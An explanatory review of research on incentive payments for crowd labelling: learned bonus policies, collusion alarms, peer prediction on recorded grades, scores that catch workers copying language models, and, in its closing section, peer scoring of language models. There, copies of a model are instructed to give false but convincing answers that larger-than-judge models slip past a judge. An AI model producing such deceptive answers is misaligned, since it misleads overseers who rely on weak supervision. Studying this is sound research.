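Quantal-response workers usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes, and a mistake is less likely the more it costs them. The idea comes from the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, explain that it replaces the all-or-nothing responses of standard game theory with smooth ones. In the simulations, the probability of making an effort is

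exp(3 × u_H) / [exp(3 × u_H) + exp(3 × u_L)]

where u_H and u_L are the worker's expected utilities with and without effort. The number 3 sets how rational the worker is. At zero, workers would choose at random, and at very high values they would almost always choose the better option.

Friedman and Mauersberger write that quantal response has had considerable success in explaining experimental data, and economists often use it as a benchmark for other theories. But Philip Haile and colleagues proved in 2008 that, without restrictions on the errors, it can fit any behaviour in a single game, so a good fit alone is weak evidence for it. Hu and colleagues chose the value of 3 instead of estimating it from people's choices.

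Multiplicative-weights workers, who shift towards whatever has paid better, start by making an effort on 20% of tasks. After each round, their odds of making an effort are multiplied by (1 + u_H) / (1 + u_L).

The table shows how often each kind of worker would make an effort if workers count utility per task. The last column shows how much paying ten workers who always make an effort reduces the requester's utility, by the formula above.

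| Bonus level | Rational | Quantal response | Multiplicative weights, after four rounds | Cost to requester per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 51% | 21% | 0.04 |
| 1 | 100% | 76% | 48% | 0.40 |
| 5 | 100% | 99.7% | 95% | 2.00 |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 4.00 |

A perfect set of labels is worth 1 per round, so by this formula a requester would lose money if it kept paying at level 5 or 10. But paying at level 5 for a few rounds could be worthwhile with multiplicative-weights workers. After four rounds at that level, they make an effort on 95% of tasks, and they keep doing so when the bonus drops to 0.1, because effort still pays slightly better than guessing. A requester who has to choose one level for all 28 rounds either gets workers who hardly improve or pays up to 0.40 per round. Guruganesh and colleagues found a similar pattern for payers who know that a worker learns from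 past pay.

The quantal-response workers are an easy test for the inference algorithm. Even if they chose at random, they would make an effort half the time, which would give them an accuracy of 0.7. A majority vote of ten such workers is right on about 90% of tasks.

Hu, Zhang and Li (2019), in *General Robustness Evaluation of Incentive Mechanism against Bounded Rationality Using Continuum-Armed Bandits*, later proposed a more demanding test, which looks for the highest level of irrationality at which a payment scheme still works. A scheme works if the desired strategy pays at least as well as any other while everybody makes mistakes, and the outcome stays above a minimum set by the designer. The method simulates different levels of irrationality to narrow down the range that contains that highest level, and it limits the probability of a wrong answer. The 2018 simulations try only one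 level, so they can't show how close the mechanism is to failing.

### Results of the simulations

The learner trained for 500 episodes. Hu and colleagues then switched off its random choices and compared it with three benchmarks.

- The best fixed bonus is whichever of the four levels does best when the requester never changes it.
- The best accuracy rule sets one bonus level for each of five bands of label accuracy, and is the best of all 1,024 such rules. The published version bases the bands on estimated accuracy, while the preprint's description uses the true accuracy.
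- The best schedule changes the bonus every four rounds and is the best of all 16,384 such schedules. No real requester could try them all on the same crowd, but it shows roughly what is possible.

The figures are the requester's total utility over an episode, averaged over five runs.

| Policy | Rational | Quantal response | Multiplicative weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed bonus | 27.6 | 21.0 | 11.7 |
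| Best accuracy rule | 27.6 | 21.0 | 12.3 |
| Best schedule | 27.8 | 21.3 | 17.5 |
| Learned policy | 27.2 | 21.0 | 15.7 |

No method did noticeably better than a fixed bonus with rational or quantal-response workers. These workers respond the same way every time, so a requester has little reason to vary its offer. The learned policy matched the fixed bonus for quantal-response workers and did slightly worse for rational ones.

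With multiplicative-weights workers, the learned policy beat the best fixed bonus by about a third and reached 90% of the best schedule. The standard deviations were about 0.4 to 0.5, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. The text of both versions gives 15.6 for the learned policy and "around 18.5" for the best schedule, which doesn't match their tables. The accuracy rule may have done poorly because its top band covers everything from 90% to 100% correct. The requester's formula values labels at 0.35 when they are 90% correct and at 1 when they are perfect, but the rule has to offer the same bonus for both.

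Hu and colleagues also paid multiplicative-weights workers by the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule. The best fixed bonus brought 11.5 and the best accuracy rule 11.9, almost the same as with Hu and colleagues' own scores. Inferring the labels made little difference to how well a fixed bonus worked, so the improvement seems to come from changing the bonus over time. They don't report a learned policy that pays by the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule, which would have settled the question.

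The figures for rational workers are higher than the printed settings allow. Perfect labels are worth 1 per round and the lowest bonus level costs the requester 0.04 per round, so the most a policy can earn over 28 rounds is 26.9, and all four policies exceed this. The simulation probably gave payments less weight than the printed formula does. The ranking of the policies may well be right, but the size of the differences depends on that weight.

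Training with real workers would also be expensive. The learner found a good policy in fewer than 100 episodes, but if each worker labels every task, 100 episodes use 2.8 million labels. The full 500 episodes use 14 million, about as many as ImageNet contains. The simulated multiplicative-weights workers also appear to start each episode afresh at 20% effort, so the learner can practise from the same starting point hundreds of times. A real requester could not reset its workers and would have to hope that the next crowd learns in the same way.

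Two of the three reviewers asked for experiments with real people. One pointed out that real workers usually fit none of the three models and have more than two levels of effort to choose from. The other, who had also called the choice of settings arbitrary, repeated the request after reading the researchers' reply. The published paper has no such experiment. It describes the tests of the learner as based on "real-world data", but the workers were simulated, and only the test of the inference step used labels from people. Dong and colleagues note that the mechanism had been tested on a single real dataset, under conditions that already satisfied its incentive theorem.

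### The collusion alarm

The preprint by Hu and colleagues proposes an alarm for crowds that give every task the same answer. For M tasks, the requester raises it if

average of ln(estimated accuracy) + ln(estimated share of the commoner label) ≥ ln[(M + 1) / (M + 3)]

When the alarm goes off, the requester sets every score to zero. Each label then earns the base payment minus half the bonus level, so without a base payment workers would owe money. Hu and colleagues expect this loss to stop workers from giving the same answer every time.

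With 100 tasks, if all ten workers answer "yes" to everything, each gets an estimated accuracy of 102/103, and the estimated share of "yes" answers is 101/102. The product of these two estimates is 101/103, which is exactly the threshold and also the highest value the signal can reach. If one worker answers "no" to a single task, the signal drops below the threshold and the alarm does not go off.

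Workers could avoid the alarm just as easily by answering "yes" to odd-numbered tasks and "no" to even-numbered ones. The inference algorithm would again rate them as almost perfect. At a bonus level of 0.1, they would each earn about 0.05 per label for no effort, while honest workers keep 0.02 after subtracting the cost of their effort. No worker would gain by being the only one to answer honestly, because honest answers would match the pattern only half the time and earn nothing. The requester would see near-perfect accuracy at the lowest bonus, so nothing would prompt its learning algorithm to change the bonus.

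Dong and colleagues add that the alarm works only if all the workers collude for an extended period. A smaller group can still do serious damage. Suppose four of ten workers follow the odd–even pattern and the other six work honestly with an accuracy of 0.9. The four agree with each other on every task, while the honest workers sometimes make mistakes. The algorithm's formula therefore gives a much higher probability to the four always being right and the other six guessing than to the truth. If the sampler settles on that explanation, the colluders collect nearly the maximum pay and the honest workers get nothing on average. With three colluders, the formula gives the true labels the higher probability.

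## Reinforcement learning tested on recorded labels

Hu and colleagues tested their payment learner on simulated workers. To get closer to a real labelling job, Dong and colleagues used four public datasets of labels that people had already given and let a reinforcement-learning algorithm set those workers' pay in each round. They still had to simulate the workers' effort, effort costs and collusion, because recorded labels don't include them.

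Their mechanism sets a separate payment for each worker and can buy a check against the truth. Unlike the 2018 mechanism, it allows more than two labels.

### A separate payment for each worker

In each round the requester posts a payment per task for every worker, the workers label a batch of tasks, and EM estimates how accurate each worker was. These estimates are the learner's state. With 39 workers, the state is a list of 39 accuracies and the action is a list of 39 payments. The reward is the requester's utility,

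estimated accuracy − η × (total pay to all workers)

averaged over the last 200 rounds. Averaging blurs the feedback. If one set of payments raises a round's utility by 20, the reward rises by only 0.1, and it stays up for 200 rounds while the learner tries other payments.

Paying each worker a separate amount can save a lot of money. The program draws each simulated worker's effort cost once, between 1 and 10, and keeps it for the whole run. If the costs are evenly spread and workers try only when the pay covers their cost, a requester who pays everyone the same must offer 10 per task to get everyone to try. A requester who knew each worker's cost could pay 5.5 on average.

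The difficulty is the number of possible actions. Hu and colleagues' learner chose between four bonus levels for the whole crowd. Four levels for each of 39 workers would make 4³⁹, or about 3 × 10²³, combinations. Dong and colleagues therefore use advantage actor-critic (A2C), a method that doesn't compare every action. The actor is a neural network that turns the state into payments, with some randomness so that it keeps trying new ones. The critic is a network that predicts the total future reward from a state. After each round the algorithm calculates

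advantage = reward + γ × (critic's value for the new state) − (critic's value for the old state)

where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.9, the reward is 1.5 and the critic's value goes from 10 to 11, the advantage is 1.5 + 9.9 − 10 = 1.4. The round went better than the critic predicted, so the algorithm adjusts the actor to make similar payments more likely.

Separate payments also let workers manipulate their own pay, because each worker's labels affect that worker's next payment. Someone with an effort cost of 3 could do poor work until the pay reached 8, and the learner would treat them as an expensive worker from then on. Liu and Chen prevent this by never using a worker's labels to set that worker's own bonus. The simulated workers never try it because they look only one round ahead. Dong and colleagues expect that workers who compare their pay with other people's may become less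 willing to make an effort, and they leave fair pay to future work.

### Buying a check

Dong and colleagues argue that a requester can't detect collusion without true answers. They therefore let the learner buy a check, which reveals the workers' true accuracy for the round and adds a percentage, α, to the total pay. To do the check, the requester might hire an expert or use tasks that already have true answers.

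The program buys a check whenever the learner gives the lowest possible payment to more than a certain share of the workers, as the learner has no separate action for buying one. Dong and colleagues interpret these low payments as a sign of uncertainty about what to pay, but they could just as well mean that cheap work has proved good enough.

This trigger also makes checks cheap. Suppose 39 workers each label the same ten tasks, the usual pay is 6 per task, the lowest possible pay is 1, and α is 20%. A check would cost 0.2 × 390 × 6 = 468 in an ordinary round, but only 78 when everybody gets the lowest pay. That is 7.8 per task, not much more than a single worker usually earns for one. A real expert would charge the same fee in both cases.

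### Replaying sudden changes

If workers collude only occasionally, the learner has few chances to find out how to respond. Dong and colleagues store past rounds in a replay buffer and train the learner on them again. The probability of choosing a round is

(distance between the states before and after it) / (largest possible distance)

When a whole crowd starts coordinating its answers, EM's estimate of every worker's accuracy jumps to 1. The learner therefore encounters these rounds more often than their number would suggest.

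How much more often the learner replays changes into and out of collusion depends on how noisy the estimates are. Suppose workers are right 64% of the time, the whole crowd colludes for one round in every 50, and the estimates are as noisy as a direct count of right answers. Changes into and out of collusion are then 4% of all changes of state. With 100 tasks per worker in each round, they make up about 18% of what the learner replays. With ten tasks, the share is only about 7%, because the estimates vary so much in ordinary rounds. A crowd that colludes all the time never causes a sudden change, so the buffer doesn't help against it.

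A2C also normally learns only from rounds that the current actor produced. Old rounds come from earlier versions of the actor, and learning from them without a correction can update the current one in the wrong direction. Dong and colleagues explain how they choose the rounds but don't describe a correction.

### The four collections of labels

The last column of the table shows the average number of labels per worker in a round. Each round covers a batch of 100 reviews for the Amazon collection and ten tasks for each of the others.

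| Collection | Question | Workers | Tasks | Labels | Labels per worker in a round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluebirds | Which of two blue species is the bird? | 39 | 108 | 4,212 | 10 |
| Crowdsourced Amazon Sentiment | Is the review about a book? | 284 | 1,011 | 7,803 | 2.7 |
| Sentiment Popularity | Is the film review positive? | 143 | 500 | 10,000 | 1.4 |
| Weather Sentiment | Which of five labels fits a tweet about the weather? | 110 | 300 | 6,000 | 1.8 |

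If EM uses only the current round's labels, it estimates the reliability of most workers in the last three collections from one to three answers each. A worker with one label can look perfect in one round and useless in the next.

The table's figures for Bluebirds differ from those of Dong and colleagues, who report 108 workers, 38 tasks and 4,212 labels. Those numbers of workers and tasks would give 4,104 labels. Both *A Design Calculus for δ-margin Majority Voting* (2021) and *How many labelers do you have?* (2022) describe 108 images with 39 labels each, which does give 4,212. Dong and colleagues probably swapped workers and images in their description but not in their program, since they also ran tests with 50 tasks per round, more than the 38 they describe.

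In the original, larger study, *The Multidimensional Wisdom of Crowds* (2010), Welinder, Branson and colleagues showed each of 200 photographs of indigo buntings and blue grosbeaks to 40 people and asked whether they could see an indigo bunting. Dong and colleagues describe the question as whether the picture contains a blue bird, which would be much easier. Tsinghua University's online list, *Datasets on Crowdsourcing*, has no entry called Bluebirds, but its "Duck" entry is exactly the same size and is probably the same file under the wrong name. For Weather Sentiment, Dong and colleagues give 330 tasks, while the Tsinghua list and the repository *crowdsourced datasets* both give 300.

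Real labels contain kinds of error that simple simulations leave out. *A Design Calculus for δ-margin Majority Voting* reports that the workers in Bluebirds were right 63.6% of the time on average. On about a third of the images, though, most of them were wrong, so a majority vote of the whole crowd mislabels those images. EM also rates workers who share the mistake as accurate.

When Welinder and colleagues asked people on Mechanical Turk whether photographs showed a duck, groups of workers differed in what they counted as one. Some picked out only ducks, others also counted grebes, and others counted both grebes and geese. Majority voting got 68.3% of the images right, and a model that allowed for such groups got 75.4%. EM assumes that workers make their mistakes independently, as they did in Hu and colleagues' simulations. Recorded labels test the inference step when that assumption may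 not hold.

They test the payments much less well. Over 600 rounds, each of the 108 Bluebirds images comes up about 56 times with 10 tasks a round and about 278 times with 50. No requester would buy the same person's label for the same photograph 278 times. Dong and colleagues also don't explain how a worker's simulated effort changes the recorded label. If it doesn't change the label, pay can't affect accuracy, and the requester's utility rises only because the algorithm learns to pay less.

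### Why a short-sighted worker would try

Dong and colleagues assume that workers can't calculate their best long-term strategy. Each simulated worker considers only the current round and chooses a level of effort close to the one that maximises

pay for the round − effort × (number of tasks)

The requester posts the pay before the work starts, so within a round it works like a fixed wage, and such a worker should do as little as possible.

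The mechanism could still reward effort over time, since a worker who looks accurate in this round might get better pay in the next. But a worker who looks only one round ahead ignores that. The other possibility is that the program makes workers try whenever the pay covers their effort cost. The settings suggest something like this, because the highest payment is 11 and the highest effort cost is 10. If so, the learner only has to find the price at which each worker starts trying, and the simulation has no workers who take the money and guess, which are the workers peer prediction rules are designed for.

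### Results for honest crowds

Dong and colleagues first compared the requester's average utility under their method and under a version of the 2018 mechanism, using the Bluebirds dataset with no collusion.

| Tasks per round | Dong and colleagues' method | Version of the 2018 mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 270 | about 200 |
| 50 | almost 1,400 | 500–600 |

Their method earns about 27 per task in the small batches and 28 in the large ones, so its fivefold rise comes from having five times as many tasks. The other mechanism falls from 20 per task to between 10 and 12. On the Amazon reviews, with 100 tasks per round, it never reached a positive average utility.

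The version of the 2018 mechanism in this test seems not to reward accuracy, which is the original's main feature. Hu and colleagues set one bonus level for everybody but multiply it by each label's score, so accurate workers earn more. Dong and colleagues describe the mechanism as paying every worker the same amount in a round, which would remove the reason to be accurate. They also replaced its learning algorithm with a deep Q-network, which uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action.

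The two methods differ in so many ways that the results can't show which difference matters. Dong and colleagues credit the separate payments and the continuous range of amounts, though they write that they restricted their method to a list of set amounts for this comparison. They report no results for a fixed payment. In Hu and colleagues' simulations, a fixed bonus did about as well as the learned policy with workers who always respond in the same way. Dong and colleagues' workers have constant costs and don't learn, so a well-chosen fixed payment for each worker might do just as well here.

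The size of the figures is also hard to explain. Accuracy in the printed formula is at most 1, so the average utility can't exceed 1 per round. The figures would make more sense if the program counted accurate labels, but they are still higher than the number of right labels recorded. Ten tasks with 39 labels each make 390 labels per round, of which only about 248 are right at the recorded accuracy of 63.6%, yet the method scored 270 even after subtracting pay. With 50 tasks, the recorded labels include about 1,240 right answers, and the method scored almost 1,400.

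The gap may arise because the scores use EM's estimates of accuracy instead of the true figures. That would favour the new method, which relies on EM, because Hu and colleagues found that EM overestimates accuracy on noisy labels by much more than their own sampler does. Simulated effort that improves on the recorded labels could also explain the gap.

### Results with collusion

In the collusion tests, workers start colluding at fixed intervals and stop only when every worker gets the lowest possible payment. Dong and colleagues compared their full method, which uses the replay buffer and buys checks on demand, with versions that lack one or both and with a version that buys a check in every round.

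| Collection | Tasks per round | Rounds between collusions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 100 | 150 | The full method beat the versions without checks or without the replay buffer |
| Film reviews | 10 | 50 | Checks on demand did about as well as a check in every round |
| Weather tweets (five labels) | 10 | 50 | The method needed both the buffer and the checks, and checks on demand did best |
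| Bluebirds | 10 | 50 | The method needed both the buffer and the checks |

The weather result makes sense, since a requester who checks every round pays for a check every round. In further tests on Bluebirds, raising the price of a check from 5% to 40% of total pay reduced the requester's utility only moderately. Dong and colleagues take this as evidence that the method would work with expensive experts. But total pay is close to its minimum whenever the learner triggers a check, so even 40% of it may be a small amount.

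In Dong and colleagues' Bluebirds tests, the method coped when workers colluded every 150 rounds or less often, which means at most five times in an 800-round run. It did worse when they colluded every 50 or every ten rounds, so the tests only partly support the paper's description of the method as robust to frequent collusion.

The design of these tests makes it hard to tell why the method works. Paying everyone the minimum ends the collusion, and paying most workers the minimum triggers a check, so a learner that has found this action gets the true accuracy and an honest crowd at once, and saves money. It may have learned from the check that the crowd was colluding, or only that better rounds follow low pay. A program that does no learning could probably do much the same by paying everyone the minimum whenever all the estimated accuracies are close to 1.

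The versions without checks show that some outside information matters, since a learner that relies on EM gets a high reward for letting the collusion continue. A clearer test would make buying a check a separate action and leave the rest of the simulation unchanged.

The colluders also don't fit the paper's definition of collusion, which requires every member to gain, because they collude on a timetable whatever they earn. The tests therefore can't show whether the payments ever made collusion unprofitable. In a real crowd, the remedy of cutting everyone's pay to the minimum would also punish honest workers. If four workers in ten collude, the other six lose pay too and may leave.

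### Incentives read off a curve

Dong and colleagues use changes in the requester's utility over time to infer that honest effort pays workers best. They don't prove this, and accept that their method makes it hard to ensure in each round. They reason that a negative utility would show that workers had no reason to supply good labels, and that a sharp drop would show that some group had manipulated the mechanism. They take a utility curve that flattens towards the end of training as a sign of an approximate Nash equilibrium.

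These inferences don't hold. The requester's utility goes up when workers earn less, so a high utility curve is no evidence that workers benefit from taking part. A crowd that answers "yes" to everything also produces a flat curve, at an estimated accuracy of 100%. The paper reports no test of whether a single worker could earn more by changing strategy. Dong and colleagues define a strategyproof mechanism as one in which more effort gives a worker higher utility, but under their formula, more effort lowers a worker's utility when pay is posted in advance.

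### Payments for data from phones

Researchers have since used reinforcement learning in mobile crowdsensing, in which people use their phones to collect measurements such as air quality or traffic speeds. The buyer again has to pay for effort it can't see. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *MARCS* that most earlier learning methods in this field let the buyer learn what to pay but overlook the participants' strategic choices. In their method, the participants are the learners.

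In *MARCS*, people's phones collect data along their usual routes through a city, and the buyer wants more data from some areas than from others. In each round, participants choose how much effort to make, and the buyer pays each of them the estimated Shapley value of their data. The Shapley value is the average amount a participant adds to the total value, over every order in which the participants could join. Suppose one participant's data is worth 6 alone, another's is worth 4 alone, and together they are worth 8 because they overlap. The first adds 6 when joining first and 4 when joining second, for an average of 5. The second adds 4 or 2, for an average of 3.

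The participants then adjust their effort by multi-agent reinforcement learning. Each participant has their own actor, but the critics use information about all of them during training. In simulations based on records of real people's movements, participants earned almost 35% more than under the best of three alternative methods, and the buyer gained by a similar amount.

Paying for labels by Shapley value would be difficult because the requester has to know the value of any group of workers' labels, which depends on how many are correct. The requester could estimate this with label inference, but colluding workers would then look valuable.

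Mu and Ma (2025), in *CIM-LP*, come closer to the labelling problem because their payments depend on an estimate of each person's reliability. Participants decide how long to spend collecting data and share a fixed budget in proportion to

time spent × credibility

If two people each spend two hours on a task with a budget of 12, and their credibility scores are 0.9 and 0.3, they are paid 9 and 3. After each task, the platform updates the scores by truth discovery, a family of methods that, like label inference, estimate the right answer and each source's reliability together. The participants use an algorithm that learns from their past rounds to decide how long to work.

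In simulations on real datasets, Mu and Ma found that participants' average utility was between 7% and 113% higher with their method than with the methods they compared it to. People who started with high credibility had gained about 550 by the tenth round, against 68 for those who started low. This rewards reliable people, but it would also penalize anyone who starts with a poor score, and a group that submitted matching false readings could probably raise its own credibility.

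*Differential privacy based incentive scheme* (2023) combines protection for participants' data with a learned payment rule for cases where the buyer doesn't know the network's parameters. *Federated Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Mobile Crowdsensing under Incomplete Information* (2026) studies federated learning, in which devices train a shared model without sharing their raw data.

The results from Wang and colleagues, Mu and Ma, and the 2023 scheme all come from simulations, so they don't show whether people respond to the payments as the simulated participants do. In the first two studies, the participants learn while the buyer follows a fixed formula, so they also don't address how a requester should learn what to pay.

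*Explaining crowdworker behaviour through computational rationality* (2024) uses deep reinforcement learning to predict how crowd workers choose between tasks and how much effort they put into each. Its predictions agreed with earlier findings about when people take part, cheat and switch tasks. Researchers could train a payment learner against simulated workers of this kind, who may be better opponents than workers who follow a script, though the earlier findings concern task design, not pay that changes from round to round.

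## Peer scores computed on recorded answers from people and language models

Dong and colleagues used recorded labels to train a payment rule. A simpler test is to compute peer scores for recorded answers and check whether the people who did the best work score highest. But the people who gave the answers weren't responding to the score, so the test can't show whether they would work harder for it or try to cheat it.

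### Students who grade each other

Students in online courses often grade each other's work, which provides plenty of suitable data. Shnayder and Parkes (2016), in *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, simulated several peer prediction rules on three million peer assessments from the course platform edX. Correlated agreement, which can count two different grades as a match if they often occur together, gave steadier rewards than the other rules. But under every rule students gained little by making an effort, because they often disagreed about the same piece of work.

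On yes-or-no questions with balanced labels, if both graders' accuracy falls from 0.8 to 0.6, their average score under the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule falls from 0.18 points to 0.02. The bonus per point needed to cover two cents of effort then rises from 11 cents to $1.

When average gains are this small, much of the reward depends on luck. Burrell and Schoenebeck (2021), in *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, point out that a student with an 80% chance of an A and a 20% chance of an F is not in the same position as one who is sure of a B. They say a rule has measurement integrity if its rewards reliably measure the quality of each person's reports. A loose version requires only that rewards separate the better half of the graders from the worse half. Stricter versions require rewards to rank all the graders correctly, or to rise in proportion to quality.

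To test this, Burrell and Schoenebeck simulated classes of 500 students who each graded four classmates' submissions per assignment, on a scale from 0 to 10. The students reported honestly, but some were too generous or too strict, and those who made less effort had noisier opinions. They then compared each student's total reward with how far the student's grades were from the true ones.

The most accurate rewards came from simple rules that reward graders for being close to a consensus grade, such as the average of the four grades. With enough assignments, these rewards tracked accuracy almost perfectly. Most peer prediction rules did worse even than output agreement. Kong's determinant rule gave everyone zero until the researchers modified the setting, probably because it needs at least 22 shared tasks when there are eleven possible grades.

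A repeat of the test on about 10,900 peer grades from four semesters of an algorithms course at Northwestern University gave noisier results, but scoring by closeness to the consensus again performed best. The "true" grades came partly from an algorithm that uses peer grades, which may have favoured that rule.

### Accurate rewards can be easy to exploit

Paying students for closeness to the average grade can reward hedging. Suppose submissions usually deserve a 7 and a student thinks one deserves a 3. A grade that low is more often a grader's mistake than a sign of a terrible submission, so the student can expect to be closer to the average by reporting 5. Burrell and Schoenebeck tested this by having one simulated student at a time switch to hedging. The student moved up the ranking under the consensus rules, no matter how many classmates were already hedging. Changing one real student's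 recorded grades at a time gave broadly similar results.

Some rules resisted such strategies better, and the best of them begins by fitting a statistical model to the grades. The model estimates how generous and how reliable each grader is. The requester can then calculate, for any two graders, how much more likely a pair of grades is for one submission than for two different submissions. This ratio determines the payment:

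payment = 1 + ln(ratio for their grades on a shared submission) − (ratio for their grades on two different submissions)

In the simulations, students gained almost nothing on average by switching to any of the strategies tested, which included hedging, giving every submission a 10 and using only a few of the grades. The rule also ranked graders more accurately than most other peer prediction rules, but less accurately than ranking them by closeness to the consensus did. Burrell and Schoenebeck tried several new rules, and none improved much on this trade-off.

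The tests cover only strategies the researchers thought of, and the real students had no reason to try any of them. The tests also leave out strategies based on shared cues, such as judging an essay by its typos.

### Workers who copy the same language model

Many crowd workers use language models, and software that detects machine-written text doesn't help when a worker only clicks on a label. Two workers who copy the same model often agree more than two careful people do, so ordinary peer scores make them look like excellent workers. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) propose a peer score for this situation in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*.

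The requester has a language model label the tasks, then groups the tasks by the model's label and computes correlated agreement within each group. On a task that the model labelled "yes", for example, a worker gains a point for matching a peer's answer and loses a point if the same answer matches the peer's answer on another task in that group. The final score is an average over the groups, weighted by their size.

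Suppose half the true answers are "yes", and careful workers and the model are both right 80% of the time. For each question, the model has a usual answer that it gives on 95% of attempts. The scores below are for the tasks that the requester's model labelled "yes".

- Two careful workers match on 68% of these tasks. Each says "yes" to 68% of them, so they would match 56.5% of the time by chance. Their score is 0.115.
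- Two workers who copy the model match on 90.5% of these tasks. Each says "yes" to 90.5% of them, so they would match 82.8% of the time by chance. Their score is 0.077.

The scores are the same for tasks labelled "no". The next table compares them with the ordinary score, which ignores the model's labels.

| Pair of workers | Ordinary score | Score conditioned on the model's labels |
|---|---|---|
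| Two careful workers | 0.18 | 0.115 |
| One careful worker and one who copies | 0.18 | 0.034 |
| Two who copy | 0.405 | 0.077 |

Under the ordinary score, a copier in a careful crowd scores as well as everyone else, and two copiers score more than twice as much as two careful workers. Conditioning reverses this, but copiers still score above zero because the model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. Copiers would score zero if the model always gave the same answer, and two copiers would score as much as two careful workers if it gave its usual answer only 90% of the time.

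Copiers could also switch to a different model. If the second model is just as accurate and consistent but its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's, two workers who copy it score 0.34. Zhang and colleagues suggest computing the score against each model that workers might be using and keeping the lowest result. This only helps if the requester includes the model the workers copied. If every copier uses a different model, their answers agree less, and older methods can identify the copiers more easily.

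### When conditioning works

Zhang and colleagues proved two guarantees. The stronger one covers every possible strategy, including doing the task and then blending one's own answer with the model's. It requires that, once the requester knows its own model's label, the workers' model answers reveal almost nothing more about the truth or about each other. No strategy can then raise the average score above the honest one by more than

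(e + 2f) × C² + 2f × C³

where C is the number of possible labels, e measures the remaining dependence between two workers' model answers, and f measures the remaining dependence between a model answer and the truth. If there are two labels and e and f are both 0.01, the limit is 0.28. That is more than twice the careful workers' score in the example, so the guarantee is useful only if the dependence is tiny.

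The weaker guarantee covers workers who, on each task, either report their own judgement or ignore it by guessing or copying. It requires only that, after conditioning, two careful workers have more in common than either two copiers or a copier and a careful worker. The example meets this condition because 0.115 is larger than both 0.077 and 0.034. Both guarantees assume that careful workers make mistakes independently of the model.

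Zhang and colleagues checked the conditions on two collections of labels. In the first, workers on Mechanical Turk judged whether 3,459 social media comments were hateful, offensive or toxic. In the second, people on Prolific gave their preferences between two language models' answers in 10,461 comparisons. Five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, each labelled everything three times. The three sets of labels stood in for those of two copiers and the requester.

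The stronger condition generally failed, because a model's answers remained related after conditioning on another attempt by the same model. The weaker condition held in nearly every case when the copiers and the requester used the same model. The exception was GPT-4 on the preference task, where two GPT-4 attempts had slightly more in common than two people's answers did (0.256 compared with 0.225 on the paper's scale).

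### Picking out the copiers

Nobody knows which of the original workers cheated, so Zhang and colleagues treated all of them as careful and replaced some with simulated cheaters. Up to 20% of each crowd copied a language model, up to 20% guessed, and up to 20% gave the most common label nearly every time. The table shows how often a randomly chosen original worker outscored a randomly chosen cheater, averaged over many crowds, when the copiers used GPT-4. A score that can't distinguish the two groups would get 0.50.

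| Task | Output agreement | Correlated agreement | Dawid–Skene | Conditioned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Offensive comments | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Toxic comments | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Preferences | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.85 |

Conditioning made little difference on the comments but a large difference on the preferences. On the preference task, correlated agreement scored 0.43 or less in the worst tenth of the simulated crowds, which means it ranked cheaters above real workers more often than not in those crowds. The equivalent figure for the conditioned score was 0.77. The conditioned score still worked on this task even though the weaker condition failed, probably because copiers were a minority and most of their peers were people.

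The advantage depends on which model the cheaters copy. When they copied GPT-3.5 on the preference task, Dawid–Skene reached 0.96 and the conditioned score 0.91. When they copied Microsoft's small Phi model, the figures were 0.97 and 0.93. In both cases, Dawid–Skene was also ahead in the worst tenth of crowds, which contradicts the paper's claim that the conditioned score was the most robust in every setting. Answers from these models may differ enough from people's to stand out without conditioning.

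The requester doesn't have to run the model on every task. In all but one of the settings tested, model labels for half the tasks were enough to beat ordinary correlated agreement.

The method has a more serious limit when the model is very accurate. In the example, if the model were right 95% of the time instead of 80%, two careful workers would score 0.034, and the bonus level needed to make up for two cents of effort would rise from 17 to 58 cents. Zhang and colleagues warn that if models become much better than people at a task, the remaining agreement between people may no longer reflect the truth, and the score could reward shared mistakes. They intend the method for subjective tasks where human judgement is the standard. Models have improved much since GPT-4, so the method may now suit fewer tasks.

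### Scoring the language models themselves

Like the requester, people who train language models may have no answer key for hard questions. The usual substitute is a second model that grades the answers, but it can accept a convincing false one. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, instead score each model by how much its answer helps predict the other models' answers.

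Several models, called participants, answer the same question. Another model, the expert, estimates the probability of one participant's exact answer, first without seeing any other answer to the question and then after reading a second participant's answer. The second participant earns

ln(probability after reading its answer) − ln(probability before)

and its total is the sum over all the other participants and all the experts. If its answer raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.5, it earns ln 2.5, or 0.92. If its answer lowers the probability to 0.1, it loses 0.69.

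Miller and colleagues also treated a report as a prediction about a peer, but their method required the requester to know the probabilities in advance. Here the expert estimates them after seeing how the same two participants answered three earlier questions. The answers usually run to several hundred words, so the score depends mostly on the reasoning rather than the final choice.

If all the models share the same beliefs about how answers are related, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives them a higher score. Qiu and colleagues also proved an approximate version of this result for models with different beliefs, provided there are enough participants and experts. The number needed of each grows with the logarithm of the number of possible answers. For free text of up to about 1,000 characters, the formula requires nearly 80,000 of each, even when the allowed gain from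 lying is as large as the limit on how much beliefs can vary. The experiments used a handful of models, so the theorem does not support their results.

### Deceptive answers and weak experts

Qiu and colleagues instructed some copies of a model to give false but convincing answers, then tested how well the peer scores separated them from honest copies. The tests used 37,079 questions from 85 subjects, and the largest participant was a model with 405 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). For comparison, a judge model graded each answer from 1 to 10. When the participants were 5 to 20 times the judge's size, its grades were worse than random guesses at identifying the honest copies. The peer score worked well with some experts less than a hundredth of the participants' size.

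In general, the peer score did better with weaker experts. Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror. A capable juror can work out most of the case alone, but a weak one depends on the witness, so honest testimony helps the weak juror much more and false testimony does much more damage.

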